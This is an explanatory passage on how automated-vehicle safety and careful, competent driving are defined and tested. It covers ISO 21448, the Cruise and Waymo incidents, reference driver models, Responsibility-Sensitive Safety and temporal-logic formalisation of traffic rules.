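- Unknown and not hazardous: nobody has considered a man who crosses with a mattress on his head, but the car would stop for him.

Analysis, simulation, a test drive or an accident can reveal a previously unknown hazardous scenario, but finding it doesn't make the car safer by itself. The developers have to modify the function so that the scenario is no longer hazardous, or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain (ODD). Exclusion works only if the car reliably stays within the ODD.

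Scenarios can also move in the other direction. A software update can introduce a hazard into a situation the car used to handle well, and a new type of vehicle on the road can create scenarios that did not exist during development. The clause on monitoring after release, which ISO added in 2022, is relevant to both.

ASAM, an association for standards in vehicle development and testing, summarises the aim in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* as proving that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. The aim refers to likelihood rather than the number of scenarios because anyone can turn one scenario into ten by varying the colour of a van. Developers can't list the unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how often the car encounters them by recording surprises during test drives, although this leaves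 open how far they would have to drive.

### An articulated bus and a fire engine

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA, traced the collision to a combination of three conditions: the automated driving system (ADS) first perceived both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late because its software wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it.

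This was a performance insufficiency in the prediction software, triggered by the three conditions together. Nothing in the report suggests that the specification allowed the car to hit a bus. But the flaw came in with a software release on 12 January 2023, so an engineer might reasonably call it a bug. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be seen as systematic faults, but holds that they need additional measures. The release may have made a previously harmless scenario hazardous ten weeks before the collision revealed it. Cruise updated the software on all affected vehicles within two days, and the recall covered 300 units.

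In the second collision, on 17 August 2023, a fire engine on its way to an emergency struck a Cruise robotaxi that had entered a San Francisco junction on a green light, injuring the passenger. According to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023), police said the fire engine had its lights and siren on. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited Cruise to 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night while it investigated.

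The DMV did not give a cause when it announced these limits, but Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) gives its preliminary analysis. Buildings hid the fire engine until it was close to the junction. The fire engine was also driving in the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. Cruise says that the robotaxi identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. The robotaxi braked, but too late to avoid the collision.

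Both kinds of insufficiency seem to have contributed. The car had difficulty predicting the fire engine's path, which was a performance insufficiency. Its response to the siren suggests that the specification was insufficient, because a careful driver who hears a siren slows down before seeing where it comes from.

Cruise's later changes fit this reading. Cruise's *How we're improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* describes better prediction of whether a fire engine will cross on red, which is an improvement in performance. It also describes a new behaviour, in which the car slows to 70% of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren. As with the van, the car slows down for something it can't yet see. Where the limit is 50 km/h, it slows to 35 km/h, which cuts its stopping distance from about 21 to about 12 metres under the assumptions used for the crossing.

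### What still counts as success

ISO 21448 starts with the specification of the function, and its terms can be used to describe good driving. The description of a use case can include the desired behaviour, and a "driving policy" is the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions. But the developer has to decide which behaviour is desired and which actions are acceptable. ISO defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the limits of the technology, and notes that it may differ from what the driver expects.

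ISO 21448 still defines success as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards. An incomplete specification counts as insufficient only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse. Suppose nobody has specified what the car should do when a pedestrian at a crossing waves it through, so it waits for four minutes. The omission is an insufficiency of specification if it leads another driver to run into the back of the car, but not if the passengers merely arrive late. The standard therefore gives developers a reason to specify how fast the car should approach the crossing, but little reason to specify when it should drive on.

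### Koopman and Widen's proposal

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that the definitions are too narrow even for safety alone. They compare the two ISO standards with UL 4600, an autonomous vehicle standard built around the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Malfunctions | Functional insufficiencies | The whole system, without restriction to either |
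| What counts as damage | Injury to people | Injury to people | Injury to people or animals, damage to property or the environment |
| Condition for safety | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk | Acceptable overall risk, as defined in the safety case |

One comparison of the standards finds that ISO 26262 assumes that the design intent is safe, whereas ISO 21448 allows for gaps in it but assumes that developers can close enough of them before release. UL 4600 makes more provision for uncertainty at release, since it requires developers to track safety indicators and learn from problems in the field, but it lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means.

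Koopman and Widen then use incidents involving robotaxis and other automated vehicles to identify four tasks that human drivers used to perform and that the definitions cover poorly. One is coping with an open world, which may contain a very large number of extremely rare hazards. Suppose there are 10,000 such hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million kilometres. It will meet one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average, and fixing that hazard removes only a ten-thousandth of the problem. If real traffic is like this, developers can't reach an acceptable risk before release just by finding hazards one at a time.

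An ADS also has to enforce its own limits. A pilot is supposed to notice bad weather and avoid it, but a driverless car must itself detect that it has left its ODD. This is particularly hard for a system that learned from data. If few people in its training data wore yellow, the system might not recognise a road worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person.

Traffic is also a system that no carmaker controls. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. None of these definitely harmed anyone, but a robotaxi that stops because of uncertainty in its software can reduce its own risk of a collision while delaying an ambulance. Koopman and Widen think it impractical for a carmaker to analyse every such effect and suggest rules of behaviour instead, such as leaving the traffic lanes when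 a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates.

Some legal and ethical limits do not depend on total harm. NHTSA oversaw a recall of a driving system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that such rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and improve safety overall. They expect people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer had automated a violation of traffic law.

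The proposed definitions replace the single test of unreasonable risk with a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system. A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all the constraints. One will usually limit total risk, but others can protect particular groups or require the car to obey the law.

Koopman and Widen also redefine several related terms. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, and depends on how much these matter to stakeholders. Losses include harmful effects on society, such as blocked emergency services. A safety case is no longer limited to a "given environment", because the car must remain acceptably safe when it leaves its ODD. Safety engineering continues throughout the product's life and must involve more than testing.

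These definitions bring safety closer to a success-oriented specification, since "make way for a fire engine" states what the car should do. But a list of constraints can have gaps, just as a list of hazards can, and the definitions don't settle what happens when stakeholders make incompatible demands. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

### Positive risk balance

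Parts of the industry prefer a simpler definition of safety called positive risk balance. It requires automated vehicles to pose less risk than human drivers, for example by having fewer crashes than the average driver. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as one condition among several. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and Cruise made it the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

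Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is attractive mainly because it covers all hazards in a single total and is easy for the public to understand, but the baseline is hard to choose. An average that includes drunk drivers in old cars is easier to beat than one for sober drivers in new cars, and neither is informative if the drivers used different roads from the robotaxis.

A favourable total can hide who bears the risk, as with the quantitative risk norm. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 40 of every 50 would be afterwards, and the risk balance would still be positive.

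Regulators do not necessarily accept a good average either. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has historically looked for specific defects and patterns of harm, without considering the net effect. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites "an unreasonable risk to public safety" as grounds for suspending permits immediately.

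### A partial defence of the existing definitions

Nolte and colleagues, most of them engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, agree that safety involves more than physical harm but don't think this requires a new definition of risk. They point to ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" without restricting the objectives. The usual technical definition of risk also works if harm includes violations of what stakeholders value, such as mobility or legality. A robotaxi that strands its passengers would then cause harm. They object that Koopman and Widen's term "loss" mainly shifts the complexity elsewhere and describes the effects of harm more than the harm itself.

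Koopman and Widen anticipate the suggestion that engineers could simply interpret the old terms more broadly. They reply that companies that mainly want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. This objection is convincing for ISO 26262, which explicitly limits harm to physical injuries to people. It is less convincing for ISO 31000, whose definition is already broad.

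A more important disagreement is about trade-offs. Nolte and colleagues want developers to document how they balance values such as physical well-being and mobility. If rolling through stop signs prevented injuries, developers could weigh that benefit against breaking the law. Koopman and Widen's constraints would rule out the manoeuvre however large the benefit, as long as stakeholders insisted on obeying the law.

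Nolte and colleagues also show that unclear definitions cause practical problems in regulation. One provision of Germany's rules for driverless vehicles forbids any danger to life and limb, but no vehicle can guarantee that there will be none. Another allows danger that doesn't significantly exceed the general risk of local traffic. The rules also require a time to collision of more than 3 seconds at junctions. A manufacturer that deviates from this can follow ISO 26262 to show that its safety evaluation is state of the art, although too small a gap is a functional insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448.

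They consider the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the most consistent of the laws they reviewed. It requires vehicles to drive to "an acceptably safe standard", at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the details to later regulation. The UN and EU rules similarly define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. To apply any of these tests at the crossing, engineers need to know how fast such a driver would approach the parked van.

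## Describing good driving through competencies and reference drivers

Engineers can describe careful and competent driving without writing an exact rule for every situation. One way is to list what a good driver can do, such as merge onto a motorway or give way at a crossing. Another is to build a reference driver, a model of a careful human driver, and compare its behaviour with that of the ADS in the same situation.

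### Lists of abilities

A behavioural competency is a driving ability that an ADS must show, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle. California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, drew up an early list of 28. It includes merging at high speed, following the directions of a police officer, and yielding to pedestrians and cyclists at crossings. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, added 19 more in its 2017 safety report, among them responding to school buses and crossing railway lines.

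In 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for evaluating competencies. It relies less on a universal list, because developers select the competencies that their ODD calls for and decide how to measure them. A robotaxi that stays in the city centre does not need to merge at high speed, but it may need to deal with trams.

A car that never moves would fail almost every entry in a catalogue of driving competencies, so the catalogue requires the car to drive, which a list of unwanted events does not.

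### One entry made measurable

Nobody can test "yield to a pedestrian at a crossing" until somebody has decided when the duty begins, what counts as yielding and when the car may drive on. For the crossing with the parked van, a team might write the following conditions (the numbers are illustrative):

- The duty begins when a person is on the crossing, or is within 1 metre of the kerb and moving towards it.
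- The car stops at least 1 metre before the crossing. If the person was visible from 40 metres or more, it brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared.
- It waits until the person has left its side of the road.
- It moves off within 3 seconds after that.

A tester can check all of these, but each number can be wrong. The 1-metre limit excludes a boy who is 3 metres from the kerb and running. A limit on braking can even make a car more dangerous if applied too broadly. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, give the example of insurers who charge drivers more for braking hard. Hard braking is a common way to avoid a collision, so the higher premium penalises drivers for avoiding crashes.

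The conditions also apply only once somebody is visible, so a car that passes the van at 50 km/h with nobody in view satisfies all of them.

Catalogues also give little guidance on combining competencies. If a fire engine comes up behind the car while a man with a walking frame is on the crossing, the car has to yield to both, but two separate entries do not determine how. Entries also do not specify how reliable a competency must be. A car that yields 999 times out of 1,000 has the competency in an everyday sense, but at that rate a busy robotaxi could fail to yield every few weeks.

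Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, observe that virtual tests mostly focus on avoiding collisions. They propose linking competencies to criteria for careful and competent driving, and applying these to single scenarios and to a car's overall behaviour.

### What road users expect of each other

The first person known to have died in a car crash in the United States was a pedestrian in a situation much like the one at the crossing. In 1899, an electric taxi hit Henry Bliss after he got off a streetcar in New York. A parked truck had forced the taxi to pass unusually close to the streetcar. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, use the case to ask what makes driving good. The taxi driver broke no traffic law, because the city had no traffic code until 1903, and he may have had no chance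 to stop. But he could perhaps have expected passengers to get off the streetcar and slowed down beforehand.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues ground good driving in the expectations of road users, which they divide into three kinds:

- Empirical expectations concern what drivers will do. Many of them speed.
- Normative expectations concern what drivers ought to do. They ought to keep to a safe speed.
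- Furtherance expectations concern what drivers could do to improve traffic as a whole. After a minor motorway collision, both drivers could leave at the next exit instead of stopping on the hard shoulder, where other vehicles may hit them.

They define good driving by the normative expectations that a society shares, as far as these are feasible. Stopping distances show how feasibility limits these expectations. An average car in 2021 needed 132 feet (40 metres) to stop from 60 mph (97 km/h), and a sports car later set a record of 86 feet (26 metres). It is reasonable to expect a car to stop in 125 feet, but not in 75.

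Good driving in this sense includes courtesy as well as safety. A manoeuvre must be safe to count as good driving, but it need not be courteous.

This gives developers a principled reason to depart from average human behaviour. If most drivers pass the van at 50 km/h but most people think they should slow down, the ADS should slow down, although this reasoning does not specify by how much. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues criticise the ethical driving rules in one ISO standard for offering little practical guidance, but their own account still needs a quantitative model before anyone can use it to judge a manoeuvre.

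### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains two reference driver models. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and guidance on what is preventable comes from simulating a competent and careful driver. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the system should avoid it too.

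Suppose another car cuts in from the next lane. The regulation's first model responds in these steps:

1. It perceives the cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
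4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

For example, if the model is driving at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before braking starts and by another 7 metres before the speeds match. The model therefore avoids the collision if the gap was at least about 17 metres when the other car began to leave its lane. With a gap of 12 metres it would crash, and the collision would count as unpreventable under the regulation's guidance.

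The second model describes a driver who anticipates risk and brakes in proportion to it. It uses two measures between 0 and 1. The proactive measure P rises when the gap becomes shorter than a careful driver would like, and the critical measure C rises when a collision is imminent. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the deceleration in metres per second squared is:

4P if C = 0, and 4 + 2C if C > 0

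The model therefore brakes gently at first and never harder than 6 metres per second squared.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had avoided it by braking. They then replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

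The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The regulation's guidance would class these three crashes as unpreventable, although an ordinary driver had prevented each of them. The second model braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample somewhat favours the humans, since a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a crash. Even so, the two models differ so much that they can hardly both represent the same competent and careful driver.

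### How fast to approach the van

Both models mainly describe how a driver responds to another vehicle. At the crossing, a good response may come too late. A car's stopping distance d depends on its speed v, the reaction time t and the deceleration a:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, slightly less than the 7 assumed so far, after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h. Only the slower car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead.

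"Careful" thus becomes a statement about approach speed. Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table compares the 0.5-second reaction with the 1.15 seconds that the regulation's first model takes to start braking. Both columns use an assumed deceleration of 6 metres per second squared.

| Distance at which a pedestrian may step out | Highest speed with a 0.5 s reaction | Highest speed with a 1.15 s reaction |
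|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 22 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 23 m | 50 km/h | 40 km/h |

If an ADS reacts faster than a human driver, it can approach a pedestrian at a higher speed and be just as safe for her. She may still find it alarming, because she judges the car by how people drive.

The equation gives a speed for each distance, but somebody also has to choose the distance. A driver who allows for a child running out 3 metres ahead would have to slow to 13 km/h, and doing so beside every parked van would bring traffic on some streets close to a standstill. That choice is a value judgement about how unlikely an event a careful driver must allow for.

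### An attentive driver who does not exist

Waymo's best-known reference driver is NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This hypothetical driver is never drunk or tired and never looks at a phone. No real person matches it, because even good drivers are sometimes inattentive.

NIEON's response time depends on how suddenly a surprise develops (Waymo, 2022). The model reacts quickly if the vehicle in front brakes hard, but takes longer if a situation gradually becomes dangerous. Waymo's researchers fitted the response times to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the road.

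Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study that first appeared in 2022. They started from reconstructions of fatal crashes that occurred over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. In earlier simulations, they had replaced one of the human drivers in each crash with Waymo's ADS. The ADS avoided all of the collisions when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

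The comparison with NIEON used 16 simulated cases in which Waymo's ADS had to brake or swerve urgently because of what someone else did. It excluded cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, since neither the ADS nor NIEON could have done much about them.

| | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

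NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. The risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's ADS than with NIEON in all 16 cases. This consistency is more impressive than the difference of two collisions, which could easily be due to chance. But all four authors worked at Waymo, which built both the ADS and the reference driver, and the cases come from a single suburban area.

The most important limitation for the crossing is that NIEON has the same speed and position as Waymo's ADS when the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to isolate the response to the conflict. Suppose an ADS passes the van at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The ADS reacts in 0.5 seconds and hits her at 45 km/h. The reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and hits her at 50 km/h. The ADS outperforms the reference driver, although a careful human would have been driving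 at 30 km/h and would have stopped.

The same question arose after a real collision in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h), and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), according to its model. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Waymo's model cannot be used to judge this, because it assumes that the human starts at the same speed as the robotaxi.

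According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the ADS must do at least as well as NIEON within each group of scenarios, in both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. A further weakness of this criterion is that it compares group totals, so the ADS can pass despite hitting somebody whom NIEON would have avoided, as long as it does better in other scenarios in the group.

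Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD (reference driver), which simulates how a driver revises beliefs about what others intend and then chooses between braking, swerving or both. It can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, as the crossing requires. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can examine how the model behaves near a parked van. Whether it slows to 30 km/h will still depend on the assumptions they give it about who might be standing there.

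### Fire crews, strandings and school buses

Robotaxis have also harmed people's interests without crashing into anyone. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) notes that broader definitions of harm can include flawed interactions with emergency responders. San Francisco's emergency services counted such cases, including robotaxis that drove into taped-off streets or blocked fire engines.

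California PATH's list already had entries for yielding to emergency vehicles and following first responders' directions. They fit a moving fire engine better than a hose lying across the road. A developer could have tested these entries thoroughly without covering what the cars encountered.

NIEON would not have helped with a robotaxi standing in front of a fire station, because it responds to an impending collision and there is none. A reference driver described in words works better in such cases, because any careful person would keep out of a street where firefighters are laying hoses.

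The mass strandings show that cars can each behave competently and still cause a bad result for a city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked some junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is correct, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that the answers came slowly. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so testing a single car at a single junction would probably have revealed no fault.

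The school bus failures are harder to excuse because Waymo had included school buses in its list of competencies in 2017. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December because of the software.

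The district reported further cases in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry. According to its preliminary report on one case, the robotaxi stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The software had detected the need for a check, but the car and its remote staff together still failed to yield.

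In this case, the catalogue included the right ability and the law defined the right behaviour, but there was no evidence that the whole system performed it reliably. Comparison with a reference driver designed for collisions would again have revealed no fault, since the cars did not hit any children.

### Whose driving, and how good

Critics can fairly ask whose driving counts as careful. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that ability varies between drivers, so a less skilled driver can be a poor reference in a critical situation, while an overly careful one reduces mobility. Customs also differ by region, so a lane change that seems aggressive in one may be normal in another.

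Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would answer that the reference should represent what a society agrees drivers ought to do, regardless of who actually drives that way. This works for drunk driving, which hardly anyone defends. They acknowledge that there is no such agreement about hands-free phone calls while driving. The right speed for approaching a parked van may be just as unsettled. An explicit model at least puts the disagreement into numbers, so anyone who thinks 0.75 seconds is too slow can calculate what a different value would change.

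Another objection is that a human standard may be too low for a machine that never gets tired and can look in all directions at once. Under the UN regulation, an ADS is expected to prevent some collisions that its model driver cannot. Defenders can reply that a reference driver sets a minimum, and that NIEON already outperforms real drivers because it is never distracted. But a minimum can easily become the target. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues hold that the risk can be reasonable even when a severe collision results, if the ADS drove properly. The family of someone a better system would have saved may disagree. The standard could rise over time, since Fraade-Blanar and colleagues allow furtherance expectations to become normative, but someone would have to update the models.

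Finally, a car can be competent at each part of driving and still drive badly, as the examples of the power cut and the pedestrian with a fire engine behind the car show. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest judging single manoeuvres separately from the longer chain of events, including what each road user could have done instead. This would catch a car that handles every step acceptably but creates the problem it then solves, such as one that passes the van too fast and then brakes very well. It would have caught the blackout problem only if someone had simulated hundreds of cars requesting help at the same time.

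## Writing driving rules that a machine can check

Two people can watch the same recording and disagree about whether a car yielded to a pedestrian. Engineers can settle such questions in advance by writing a formal specification, which states a rule in mathematics or logic. They must replace every vague word in the rule with a number or a definition so that a computer can calculate from recorded positions and speeds whether the car followed it.

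### A formula for the safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology. They present it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

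The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum distance d:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

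The formula adds up how far the rear car travels before it stops in the worst case, then subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at no more than 8. If the rear car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the distance is:

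d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance falls from 55.1 to 27.6 metres and the required gap falls to about 13 metres. The longer gap needed with gentler braking is roughly the two seconds driving instructors teach, while the 13-metre gap is less than 0.7 seconds.

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous once the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond properly. After the response time, it brakes by at least b until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it doesn't start. Similar definitions apply sideways, and a situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close in both directions, so cars can still drive side by side.

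Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this response prevents collisions. A car that sets off at a safe distance stays safe until the gap becomes too small. Its response then either restores a safe gap or brings it to a standstill, with no collision before then. If everyone on the road complied, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the part of the proof about cars driving one behind the other, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

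### What the formula leaves to others

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. If a developer made B very large to be safe, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example with weaker braking, the distance would grow from 40 to 65 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set values like B.

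If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it even if it has done everything RSS requires. The model therefore limits the collisions for which a car is to blame, but it limits all collisions only if everyone else behaves as assumed. This divides responsibility sensibly between drivers, but passengers may still be injured in a car that is not to blame.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. RSS doesn't determine which lane a car should take, whether it should pass a stationary van or when it should set off, and a car that never leaves its parking bay complies fully. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to allow agile driving, but a separate part of the software has to choose the manoeuvre.

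Such models depend on assumptions about how other road users will behave. IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, has published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions about foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider for a set of scenarios. IEEE's working group has since added an amendment and a guide to choosing values. The standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and the working group states that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

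The values need evidence from real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four scenarios from recordings, but left scenes with hidden road users to future work. That omission matters at the crossing, where the car has to make assumptions about a person it can't see.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 prescribes neither how the automated car itself should behave nor how to check conformity, and that two conforming cars may be unsafe together. Suppose one developer assumes that cars brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared and designs its own car to brake at 6. By the formula, this car would keep a distance of about 14 metres in the example above, but it would need 22 metres behind another company's car that can brake at 8.

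### Translating a traffic law

RSS covers collisions, whereas traffic law also covers stop signs, solid lines and priority. Researchers often translate these laws into temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic.

*From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) takes a rule from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic: stop if pedestrians are using a crossing or intend to use it. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) formalises a simpler version:

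□(p → ¬c) ∧ ◇t

Here p means that a pedestrian is on the crossing, c that the car is on it, and t that the car has reached its target. The formula requires that the car is never on the crossing at the same time as a pedestrian, and that it eventually reaches its target. The second requirement rules out a car that never moves, but sets no deadline for arrival. The formula is written in linear temporal logic, which, as *TR2MTL* (2024) notes, can't express durations. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic can, because they attach a time interval to each operator.

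Signal temporal logic can also measure how well a car complied with a rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure, called robustness. For a condition of the form "x is at least 0", the robustness is x. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole drive. The car kept the rule if the result is positive and broke it if the result is negative.

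Take the rule "whenever a person is on the crossing, the car is at least 1 metre short of it". Let w be how many metres the person is inside the crossing (negative if outside), and let d be the distance in metres from the car's front to the crossing. The rule means "either the person is outside or d is at least 1", so its value at any moment is the larger of −w and d − 1.

| Moment | w | d | −w | d − 1 | Value |
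|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She waits at the kerb | −0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| She steps out | 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| She is halfway across and the car has stopped | 2 | 1.6 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| She has left and the car moves off | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |

The robustness is 0.6, so the car obeyed the rule with 60 centimetres to spare. If it had stopped 0.3 metres from the crossing, the robustness would have been −0.7.

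This is more informative than a pass or fail, but it reflects only the worst moment. A car that stands 70 centimetres too far forward for one second gets the same value as one that stands there for a minute. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. Violations of different rules are also hard to compare, because one may be in metres and another in kilometres per hour.

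A formula also assumes that the car knows whether p is true. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* simulated a pedestrian whose movements were uncertain, and let the car accept risk up to a set limit. The higher the limit, the closer to the crossing the car stopped. Hitting the pedestrian carried a penalty of 8, and when the limit was 10, the car drove into her. Adjusting the limit gave sensible behaviour at the crossing but not in more complex scenes, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

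### Words that resist translation

The formula for the crossing omits the part of the law that protects people who intend to cross, because it applies only once somebody is on the crossing. German law poses the same difficulty, since drivers must let anyone cross who recognisably wants to, and must then approach at a "moderate" speed. The 1-metre limit in the earlier yielding example excluded a boy running towards the kerb, but a 5-metre limit would also include people who are only walking to a bus stop.

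*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". It formalises a set of rules for dual carriageways and tries them on a public dataset. These roads are a good place to start because they have no crossings and few pedestrians. Encoding a whole traffic code is so hard that researchers often begin with a subset like this, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

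Robustness helps with words like "sufficient" in "sufficient distance" because it measures how far a car was from the limit, though somebody still has to choose the limit. "Reasonable" is harder to translate because it has no single scale. A court judging whether a driver took reasonable care can consider the rain, the time of day, a nearby school and anything else that turns out to matter, while a formula can consider only the circumstances its author listed beforehand.

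Translation can also change a law unintentionally. The Vienna Convention forbids overtaking a vehicle that slows down or waits at a pedestrian crossing. *From Specifications to Behavior* rephrases this as a ban on overtaking any vehicle that has a crossing immediately in front of it. The new version is easier to check because the computer doesn't need to determine why the vehicle has stopped, but it forbids passing even a van parked just before a crossing.

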